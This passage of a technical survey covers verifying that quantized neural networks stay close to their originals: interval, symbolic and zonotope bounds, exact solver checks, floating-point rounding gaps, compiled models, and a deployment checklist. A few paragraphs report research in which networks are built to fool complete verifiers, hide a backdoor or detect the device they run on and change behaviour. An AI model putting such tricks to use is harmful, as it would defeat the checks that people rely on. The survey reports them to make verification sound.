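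The interval version of the analysis keeps a range for each difference. The symbolic version keeps linear upper and lower bounds for each network in terms of the inputs, and subtracts these before substituting the input ranges. Terms in the shared inputs can then cancel, so the bounds are usually tighter, but the calculation takes about twice as long.

Zhang and colleagues compared both versions against separate bounds on digit classifiers. They used 30 images, changes of up to three grey levels per pixel, and error tolerances of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, giving 150 tasks per network. The table shows the results for 8-bit networks, and each cell lists separate bounds, the interval version and the symbolic version, in that order.

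| Hidden layers | Average width of the error range | Tasks proved, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 7.95 / 0.89 / 1.02 | 64 / 135 / 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 24.58 / 5.99 / 2.14 | 0 / 66 / 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 55.42 / 40.84 / 3.48 | 0 / 0 / 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 32.43 / 8.99 / 2.39 | 1 / 50 / 128 |
| 4 × 1024 | 226.1 / 226.1 / 6.20 | 0 / 0 / 27 |

Tracking intervals works well for one hidden layer but loses its advantage as layers are added. On the deepest network, it does no better than separate bounds, while the symbolic version gives a range 36 times narrower.

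The symbolic version can also do much worse than separate bounds. On a 4-bit ACAS Xu network at the smallest radius, separate bounds gave an average width of 0.70 and proved 15 of 25 tasks, while the symbolic version gave an average width of 145.7 and proved none. With 10 bits, the symbolic version proved all 25 and separate bounds proved none. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 4-bit result to large rounding errors that grow from layer to layer in the symbolic calculation. Since every method here is sound, a user can run several and keep the overlap of their ranges.

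#### The exact stage

If the differential analysis can't prove the bound, QEBVerif describes both networks in one mixed-integer program and asks for an input whose error is at least ε. The absolute value needs only one extra switch. For a difference d,

|d| = 2·max(d, 0) − d,

and the maximum has the same encoding as ReLU. QEBVerif also adds the ranges it found for the hidden-neuron differences as constraints, which gives the solver a link between the two networks. This stage makes the tool complete.

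Zhang and colleagues tested the full procedure on 2,700 tasks, allowing up to an hour and 24 threads for each. The networks were an ACAS Xu network and four digit classifiers with up to 1,024 hidden neurons, each quantized at 4 to 10 bits. The symbolic analysis alone proved 60.19% of the tasks. The exact stage raised the share of verified tasks to 85.67%, and the extra constraints raised it to 88.59%, verifying 79 more tasks. The extra constraints didn't help the solver on some tasks.

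QEBVerif's bound covers only the score of the label that the original network predicts. This isn't enough to prove that the two networks agree on the label, because the quantized network could raise another label's score by any amount.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a link between error and robustness, using 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the one-layer classifier on 30 images at three radii. The 8-bit version was more robust and had smaller errors, which hardly changed as the radius grew. The 4-bit version's errors increased with the radius while its robustness fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest using error bounds to choose a bit width. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two versions of one network, and the non-monotonic cases described earlier show that fewer bits don't always mean less robustness.

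### Checking every output of a PyTorch network

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, extend the exact check to all outputs. They call two networks δ-equivalent on a region if, for every input in the region, each output of one network differs from the corresponding output of the other by less than δ. If the original network's highest score exceeds every other score by at least 2δ throughout the region, δ-equivalence implies that both networks assign the same label.

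Their tool, EQEV, reuses EQV's integer encoding of PyTorch's arithmetic. It also has to model the rounding of the input, because the original network receives the unrounded input. A verifier that checks only the quantized network can start from the rounded input.

The solver now has two networks to handle, so EQEV divides each problem among hundreds of processors. It splits the problem in two stages:

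1. It creates two subproblems for each output. One asks whether the quantized score can be at least δ above the original, and the other whether it can be at least δ below. A digit classifier with 10 outputs has 20 subproblems.
2. If a subproblem is still unsolved after a set time, EQEV divides the range of the quantized output into up to 14 pieces and creates a subproblem for each piece.

Splitting on ReLUs, as verifiers for ordinary networks do, is less effective here. Even with every ReLU fixed, the quantized network's rounded values must still be whole numbers, so the problem remains hard. There are also twice as many ReLUs to split. Splitting nine of them creates 512 subproblems, more than the 336 processors used in the experiments.

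After dividing a subproblem, EQEV keeps the original running because the solver may be close to an answer. Each process also runs the same subproblem with several solver settings at once. Solving times for such problems vary unpredictably, and a smaller subproblem sometimes takes longer than the one it was divided from.

Huang and colleagues tested 100 digit images per setting and allowed 30 minutes for each. The table gives the number of images left undecided at a radius of four grey levels. The first method ran Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, with 20 threads, and the other two used all 336 processors.

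| Hidden layers | δ | Gurobi alone | Splitting on ReLUs | EQEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 1.7 | 97 | 100 | 36 |
| 1 × 100 | 1.9 | 86 | 85 | 61 |
| 1 × 100 | 2.1 | 46 | 46 | 25 |
| 1 × 100 | 2.3 | 18 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 × 100 | 1.7 | 99 | 92 | 35 |
| 2 × 100 | 1.9 | 100 | 98 | 62 |
| 2 × 100 | 2.1 | 100 | 99 | 73 |
| 2 × 100 | 2.3 | 100 | 100 | 92 |

Huang and colleagues chose these values of δ because they are close to the largest true difference for most images, where the question is much harder than at values further away. For the one-layer network at this radius, EQEV found a difference of at least 1 for every image and proved that it always stays below 3. The 100 proofs that it stays below 3 took 2,633 seconds in total. Bound propagation on the combined networks settled none of the harder cases in the table.

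If the bound on each score is 3, proving that quantization preserves the label requires the original network's winning score to exceed every other score by at least 6 throughout the region.

#### A rough comparison with QEBVerif

Huang and colleagues also ran a modified QEBVerif on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and concluded that EQEV verifies more instances. That holds at δ = 1.7, where QEBVerif left 85 images undecided at radius 4 and EQEV left 35. But at δ = 2.3, QEBVerif left fewer images undecided than EQEV, 62 compared with 92.

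We can learn little about the tools from either result. The two networks had different weights, quantization schemes and input scaling, so the same δ could be hard for one and easy for the other. At δ = 2.3, QEBVerif settled 30 of its 38 images with bounds alone. EQEV also had 336 processors, while QEBVerif's solver had 20 threads.

#### Equivalence on every possible image

If the radius is large enough to cover every possible input, the property becomes global δ-equivalence. For the one-layer network and a small convolutional network, EQEV found inputs on which the original and quantized outputs differ by at least 20, in under three minutes each. Equivalence also failed at δ = 20 for a second convolutional network. For the two-layer network, EQEV proved that equivalence fails only at δ = 1.7 and could not decide the property for larger values of δ.

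Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to calibration, which preserves the network's behaviour only on inputs similar to the training data. An arbitrary pattern of pixels can push activations far outside the calibrated range, where the quantized network clips them and the original doesn't. A useful error bound for these networks therefore has to be local and proved separately for each region.

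### Zonotopes that round and clip in one step

Debbas and colleagues look for a faster alternative to QEBVerif's symbolic analysis. They use zonotopes, which describe every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns called noise symbols, each between −1 and 1. The example input from 0 to 1 becomes

x = 0.5 + 0.5·e0,

where e0 is a noise symbol. With quantized weights and one new symbol for the rounding error of each neuron, the activations are

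h1 = 0.25 + 0.25·e0 + 0.125·e1

h2 = 0.125 + 0.125·e0 + 0.125·e2.

In the output h1 − 2·h2, the centres and the e0 terms cancel, which leaves 0.125·e1 − 0.25·e2, a value between −0.375 and 0.375. The original network's output cancels to exactly 0 in the same way, so the error bound is 0.375. This is tighter than the 0.475 from tracked intervals because both neurons use the same symbol e0 for their shared input.

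| Method | Parameter-only version | With rounded activations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Tracked intervals | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| Zonotopes | 0 | 0.375 |
| True maximum error | 0 | 0.25 |

The study's main new idea is to enclose rounding and clipping together. Enclosing them separately adds two noise symbols per neuron, and the second enclosure must also cover the slack from the first. Debbas and colleagues instead enclose both operations in a single strip with parallel edges, and prove that no narrower strip contains the combined function. They work out six cases, depending on whether a neuron's range extends past the lower limit, the upper limit, both or neither.

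Suppose the value before rounding lies between −5 and 20 grid steps, and the network clips to the range 0 to 15. Enclosing rounding and clipping together gives a strip about 4.23 steps high, compared with 4.5 steps when the rounding is enclosed first and the clip second. The reduction at one neuron is modest, but the joint strip also uses fewer symbols, so later layers need less computation.

#### Adding constraints

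A strip can include values that the neuron can't output. If the range before rounding is 0.4 to 0.6, for example, the output is 0 or 1, but the strip allows anything from −0.1 to 1.1. Constrained zonotopes add inequalities that exclude the values below 0 and above 1. They also add two inequalities for each unstable ReLU in the original network, because its output can't be negative or less than its input.

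The drawback is that the verifier can no longer compute the bounds by adding up coefficients. It has to solve two linear programs per output, one for the smallest error and one for the largest. If either takes more than two seconds, the method uses the plain zonotope's bound, which is looser but still sound. Using up to four constraints per quantized neuron made the bounds less than 1% narrower and took considerably longer, so Debbas and colleagues use the version with fewer constraints.

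#### Results on ACAS Xu

The table compares the average width of the error range computed with both kinds of zonotope and with QEBVerif's symbolic analysis on 10 ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits.

| Radius | QEBVerif, symbolic | Constrained zonotope | Plain zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| 13 | 74.0 | 111.9 | 175.0 |
| 19 | 194.4 | 326.5 | 512.2 |
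| 26 | 435.0 | 705.6 | 1108.4 |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes gave ranges about 70–85% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 65–80% less time. From radius 13 onwards, QEBVerif's ranges were narrower. QEBVerif's average time grew less with the radius, from 422 to 660 milliseconds, compared with 94 to 691 milliseconds for constrained zonotopes. Plain zonotopes were about 300 times as fast as QEBVerif on average, and they also gave narrower ranges than QEBVerif at the two smallest radii.

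Most of the constrained zonotope's advantage over QEBVerif at small radii comes from the 6-bit networks. At radius 6, its average width was 5.1 at 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. At 8 bits the widths were 5.1 and 7.6, and at 10 bits QEBVerif was slightly better, with 2.8 against 3.7. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the symbolic analysis performs poorly with coarse rounding.

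All the regions were centred on the same input, so the radius at which QEBVerif overtakes the zonotopes could differ for other inputs. The comparison also leaves out QEBVerif's exact stage. A narrower range may still be too wide to be useful. The loosest tolerance that Zhang and colleagues set for ACAS Xu was 0.4, which requires a range no wider than 0.8. The best average in the table is 1.4, though some individual networks may have narrower ranges.

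The method also analyses the two networks separately, with separate noise symbols even for the input, and subtracts the results at the end instead of tracking differences neuron by neuron. In principle, this loosens the bound. If the example's output were h1 alone, the parameter-only error would be at most 0.1, but treating the inputs as unrelated would give a bound of 0.6. Debbas and colleagues tried sharing the input symbols and found almost no difference in average width, 361.18 with sharing and 361.11 without. The looseness from later layers evidently outweighed any gain. They mention differential zonotopes, which other researchers have used to track the relationship between two networks, but nobody seems to have adapted these to rounding and clipping yet.

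### Certificates that cover most inputs

A worst-case bound fails if the error exceeds it on a single input, however rare. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes this requirement by certifying that the error is at most ε on at least a share γ of the input region, measured by volume. With γ = 0.9999, the error may exceed ε on up to 0.01% of the region.

SimCert begins with a differential analysis that gives linear lower and upper bounds on the error in terms of the inputs. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers within their ranges and calculates the mean and variance of each linear bound. Bernstein's inequality turns these into a limit on how often the bound can exceed ε. For a quantity with mean μ, variance σ² and largest deviation M from its mean, the probability of exceeding μ by at least t is at most

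exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

An earlier tool, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of the inputs, not the variance. Li and colleagues expect the variance to be small because the two networks are so similar.

The worked example has one input x, uniform between −1 and 1, and an error between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the error stays within ±0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 23.6%. The linear bounds themselves guarantee about 78%, because the upper bound never exceeds 0.43 and the lower bound stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than about −0.56. An exact calculation is harder with hundreds of inputs, so a general inequality is more useful there.

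In tests on colour-photo classifiers, SimCert at γ = 0.9999 certified radii 9–20% larger than NeuroDiff's worst-case analysis did. The classifiers were compressed by pruning, which removes neurons, so the figures don't directly measure the benefit for quantization.

The certificate doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input, and it doesn't limit the error in the uncovered part of the region, where an attacker could look for an input. The share γ also refers to random points in the region. Neighbouring pixels in a real photo are strongly correlated, so the inputs a device receives could fall in the uncovered part more or less often than random points do.

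SimCert has a more basic limit for networks with quantized activations. Its equations include the changes in weights and biases but pass the activations through an ordinary ReLU, with no rounding or clipping. For the example network, they would give an error of 0 on every input. This is correct when only the parameters are quantized, but with rounded activations the actual error exceeds 0.1 on half of the region.

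## Checking that a proof holds for the arithmetic that runs

A network with only its parameters quantized still rounds its activations, because it computes in floating point. A floating-point number has a fixed number of binary digits, and the processor rounds the result of nearly every multiplication and addition to fit. The two kinds of quantization therefore differ in how much they round activations. Rounding to multiples of 0.25 can move an activation by up to 0.125, while rounding a number just above 0.5 to 32-bit floating point moves it by at most 0.00000003.

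Anyone who gives dequantized weights to an ordinary verifier assumes that these small errors don't matter. This assumption is usually reasonable for a normally trained network that runs in 32-bit floating point. It is a poor one for 16-bit arithmetic, and it fails for weights designed to exploit it.

### How floating-point errors add up

Let u be the largest relative error of a single operation. It is 2^−24 in 32-bit floating point and 2^−11, or about 0.05%, in the ordinary 16-bit format. For a neuron with n inputs, the worst-case error in the weighted sum is roughly

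n·u·Σ|w_j·x_j|.

With 784 inputs, n·u is about 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.38 in 16-bit. With 4,096 inputs, a common width in language models, n·u is 2 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the error bound is larger than the sum itself and can't support a proof. The actual error is usually far smaller because individual rounding errors partly cancel.

The formula uses absolute values, so the relative error is worst when large terms cancel. Between 2048 and 4096, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, and 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048. Computing 2048 + 1 − 2048 from left to right therefore gives 0, while 2048 − 2048 + 1 gives 1. A verifier that uses real arithmetic treats the two sums as equal, but a device can produce either result, depending on the order in which it adds the terms.

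The example network avoids the problem because its dequantized weights are 0.5, 0.25, 1 and −2, and multiplying by a power of two causes no rounding error unless the result is extremely small or large. Its output is exactly 0 in floating point too.

### Networks that pass verification and still fail

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that refute a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network. They searched for inputs almost exactly at the edge of the safe region, where a tiny rounding error is enough to change the label. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

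The errors can be much larger if an attacker chooses the weights. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a small network in which large numbers cancel, much as in the sum above. The complete verifier MIPVerify found none of the network's counterexamples at any of the 8,500 parameter settings they tried, with any of three solvers. They then attached such a network to a digit classifier as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the classifier's behaviour, and the verifier missed it. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

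Using the same number format in the verifier and the network doesn't guarantee that their results match, because the two may add numbers in different orders. MIPVerify passes its constraints to a general-purpose solver, which rearranges them in ways the user can't easily control.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can correctly bound the output a network would have in exact arithmetic without bounding the output that a device computes. They prove that this can happen with interval analysis and its variants. They also built networks that detect features of the device, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

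#### Tests on ordinary networks

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks, which attacks like these don't show. It used a verifier that computes in exact fractions, so any wrong proof had to come from rounding in the network.

The verifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input moves. If the winning score leads every other score by m, the label is safe for all inputs within distance ε when

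m > L·ε.

With m = 3, L = 8 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 2.4, which is less than m, so the label cannot change. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, whereas earlier sections used the largest change in any single pixel.

The constant L overestimates how fast the gap changes, but not by enough to always absorb rounding errors. For each of three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found 30 wrong proofs in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009. The standard radii for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3, and a search at those radii in 32-bit arithmetic found no image that refuted a proof about a test image.

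Murray then altered the biases to make the rounding errors about a million times larger while hardly changing the network's behaviour in real arithmetic. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust at the standard radius, and the search refuted 24 of these proofs. It refuted 204 proofs for a clothing classifier and 370, or 7.9%, for a colour-photo classifier. More of the proofs could be wrong, because the search can miss counterexamples.

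If a proof about an ordinary 32-bit network has a comfortable margin, it therefore probably holds in practice. The evidence is weaker for W4A16 models, since Murray searched at the standard radii only in 32-bit arithmetic. If the weights come from someone who might want to deceive the verifier, the proof has to account for rounding.

### Verifiers that account for floating point

Murray's remedy is to subtract a bound E on the rounding error, so the condition becomes

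m − L·ε − E > 0.

In the example above, the proof still holds if E is below 0.6. The bound has to apply to the original input and every input within distance ε. Increasing L instead wouldn't work, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are. These jumps are like those in a network with quantized activations, but much smaller.

The verifier can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and use the measurements to calculate a smaller E. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the verifier proved robust.

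| Data | Real arithmetic assumed | Accounting for 32-bit rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics measurements | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

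The loss is small except for colour photos. The error bound grows with the size of the input, and a colour photo's 3,072 input values are together very large compared with the permitted change. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the classifier for 62 kinds of handwritten characters has the same hidden layers as the colour photo network and lost only 1.16 percentage points.

The method takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. It currently covers fully connected ReLU networks, and it proved nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which reduces the error. Murray leaves this case to future work. The method therefore can't yet certify a typical W4A16 model.

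DeepPoly can also account for rounding, but it loses more precision. Its GPU version for 32-bit networks verified 90.46% of the digit images as correctly classified and robust, but at most 0.02% of the images in each of four other sets. DeepPoly adds an error term for every product in its analysis, and these terms build up through the layers, while Murray's method adds a single term at the output.

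*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces floating-point operations with intervals of real numbers wide enough to include the rounding errors. A MILP solver then checks the resulting network exactly. The paper's tool, FMIPVerify, gave better results than MIPVerify on floating-point networks. According to Murray, the tests used images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

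A third approach translates the network into a C program and gives it to a general software verifier, which can model each floating-point operation. A verifier that models the right arithmetic can still give wrong answers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) compares eight such verifiers on 912 tasks. Without extra models of mathematical library functions, ESBMC answered 162 tasks, all correctly. CBMC answered 371 correctly but reported 121 violations that don't exist. PeSCo wrongly declared 10 properties true, which is a more serious error than a false counterexample.

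#### Rounding inside the verifier

The verifier also rounds in its own calculations. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the tools that assume both the network and the tool itself compute in real arithmetic. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot describe a significant gap between soundness in theory and soundness in the programs people use.

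Calculating in exact fractions closes this gap but can be very slow. The Lipschitz constant for the first layer of the colour-photo classifier takes tens of hours to calculate this way. Murray's version uses 64-bit floating point, adds a proven bound on its own error, and takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network.

### Rounding rules for quantized activations

Integer addition is exact and gives the same result in any order if no register overflows. A network that adds its products as integers therefore avoids most of the floating-point errors above. The proof depends instead on how the device rounds each sum to the activation grid.

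The verification methods in earlier sections assume different rounding rules. The plain bit shift in Henzinger and colleagues' encoding rounds down, EQV's inequalities round to the nearest integer with ties going up, and Debbas and colleagues round ties to the nearest even integer. The table gives the output of the example network with quantized activations under each rule.

| Input x | Nearest, ties up | Nearest, ties to even | Round down |
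|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

At x = 0.25, the first neuron must round 2x = 0.5. Rounding ties up gives 1, and the output breaks the limit of 0.1, while rounding ties to even gives 0, and the output is safe. If the input region is 0 to 0.25, this one input determines whether the property holds.

If a device rounds down instead of to the nearest integer, the property fails for inputs from 0.5 up to but not including 1, rather than from roughly 0.25 to 0.75. A correct proof for the region from 0.75 to 1 under rounding to nearest therefore does not hold for that device.

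PyTorch's general rounding function and ONNX's QuantizeLinear both round ties to even, so EQV's inequalities don't match either of them at every tie. The routine that rounds activations on a particular chip may use another rule, so it needs its own test. Ties matter most on devices that rescale by shifting. When a shift divides a sum by 16, one in every 16 possible sums is a tie, while ties are rare with arbitrary scales.

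The half-step bounds described earlier allow both results at a tie, so they cover every rule for rounding to the nearest integer. For a device that rounds down, the constraints have to be n ≤ v ≤ n + 1, where v is the value before rounding and n is the integer after it. When v is a whole number, these constraints also allow n = v − 1, which can cause a false counterexample but not a false proof.

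#### The rescaling factor

The device can rarely store the rescaling factor s_w·s_x/s_y exactly. Some engines multiply in floating point, while others approximate the factor with an integer multiplication followed by a shift. If v should be 0.4999999 but the device computes 0.5000001, rounding changes the activation by a whole step.

If this error has a known limit η, the verifier can repair the proof by widening the half-step bounds from 0.5 to 0.5 + η on each side, so that they include any integer the device might produce. For values up to 255, each 32-bit floating-point operation adds an error of at most about 0.000015 grid steps, so the bounds usually loosen very little.

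### Overflow, summation order and merged layers

Most integer verifiers assume that sums fit in the register. With 8-bit weights between −128 and 127 and activations no more than 255 steps from their zero point, each product has an absolute value of at most 32,640. A 32-bit register can hold the sum of more than 65,000 such products, so overflow is unlikely unless a layer is extremely wide or a bias is very large. A verifier can rule out overflow by adding up the largest possible absolute value of every term and checking that the total is within the register's limit.

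A 16-bit register is much more restrictive, and when it clips a sum, the result of integer addition depends on order too. The x86 instruction mentioned earlier adds products in pairs and limits each sum to 32,767. Suppose the four products are 32,385, 32,385, −32,385 and 0. If the instruction pairs the first two, it gets 32,767 instead of 64,770, and the final sum is 382. If it pairs the first product with the third, the final sum is 32,385, which is correct.

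The largest finite 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504, and anything much larger becomes infinity, so Murray's verifier checks for overflow before it accepts a proof. Some software replaces numbers very close to zero with zero to save time. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and provides no supported way to turn it off. A slightly larger error bound accounts for this.

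Merging layers can remove a rounding step that the verifier modelled. Suppose a network rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.25. One layer outputs 0.36, which rounds to 0.25, and the next layer doubles it to 0.5. If a compiler merges the layers and skips the first rounding, the result is 0.72, which rounds to 0.75. The merged network is more accurate here, but the proof covers only the unmerged network.

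### Compiled models

A deep learning compiler turns a model into fast code for a particular chip, partly by merging operations and reordering sums. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test how often compilation changes the label a model assigns. Their tool treats the original and compiled models as black boxes, draws random inputs around a chosen input and compares the two models' labels.

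The tool accepts the compiled model in a region around an input if the samples show that the labels differ on at most a given share of that region, and rejects it if the share is clearly larger. Otherwise it gives no verdict. By default, each kind of wrong verdict has a probability of at most 1%. This takes many samples, because if the labels differ on 1% of the region, they will still agree on all of 100 random inputs about 37% of the time.

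With a limit of 0.1%, the tool ran 840 checks on models compiled with TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, and TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler. It accepted the model in 817 checks, rejected it in 4 and reached no verdict in 19. Half of the checks needed more than about 13,000 samples. TorchInductor changed labels more often than TensorRT in 19 of 21 tasks.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss compiler faults that these checks find. When Li and colleagues changed one layer's weights by 20% in the compiled model only, just one of 1,000 test predictions changed, but the tool rejected the model around 16 of 30 inputs. They also reproduced two real faults in Torch-TensorRT, which connects PyTorch to TensorRT:

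- One replaced a smooth interpolation between pixels with the nearest pixel's value. It changed 52 of 10,000 test predictions, and the tool rejected the model around all 30 inputs it checked.
- The other affected a linear layer in a 16-bit image model. It changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions. The tool rejected the model around 21 of 30 inputs but accepted it around 3 that the fault didn't affect.

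Batch size, the number of inputs processed together, can also change a label. TensorRT uses different routines for different batch sizes. When the researchers ran inputs one at a time instead of 256 together, 4 of 25,088 labels changed for a digit classifier and 1 of 25,600 changed for a house-number classifier. No labels changed with TorchInductor.

#### What the INT8 tests measured

Li and colleagues also tested how robust models with 8-bit integer weights and activations are to random noise. They compared the quantized model's label on each noisy image with the original model's label on the clean image, so the tests don't measure how often the two models agree on the same noisy image. The tool reached a usable result for 397 of 400 inputs with simulated quantization and 199 of 200 with real TensorRT engines.

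A separate attack succeeded on 55.3% and 65.3% of the inputs it tried against the two real 8-bit engines. This doesn't contradict the robustness results, because they allow a small share of failures in each region and an attacker needs only one. Sampling is a good way to look for compilation mistakes, but it can't replace a proof that covers every input.

### Acceptance checklist

Before relying on a proof for a deployed network, check the following:

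1. Compare checksums of the model file that the verifier read and the one on the device. If the verifier used a converted copy, rebuild that copy from the deployed file. If the engine rewrites the model when loading it, inspect the rewritten version.
2. Find out how the device rounds at every step, including ties and the point at which it adds the zero point. Test it with inputs that produce ties and with negative values.
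3. Compare every scale, zero point and clipping limit with the constants in the verifier's constraints. Check how the device stores the rescaling factor, and make sure that the proof models any dynamic scales.
4. Check that the verifier and the device convert inputs in the same way, including whether they divide pixels by 255 or 256.
5. Find the width of the registers that hold sums, and prove that they can't overflow or clip unless the verifier models this.
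6. Record the engine version, compiler settings, chip and batch size. If any of them changes, repeat the comparison in the next step.
7. Write a small program that follows the verifier's arithmetic exactly, and run it and the deployed model on the same test inputs. For integer models, compare the outputs of every layer bit for bit, including on inputs that cause ties and clipping. For models with floating-point activations, compare the deployed outputs with a 64-bit run and check that the differences are far below the proof's margin. This is only evidence, because the worst input may not be in the test set. If you don't trust the source of the weights, use a verifier that accounts for rounding.
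8. Run every counterexample on the deployed model. If one fails to reproduce, find out why before accepting any proof from the same setup. The cause may be a harmless tie or a small tolerance in the solver, but it may also be a difference in arithmetic that makes the proofs wrong.
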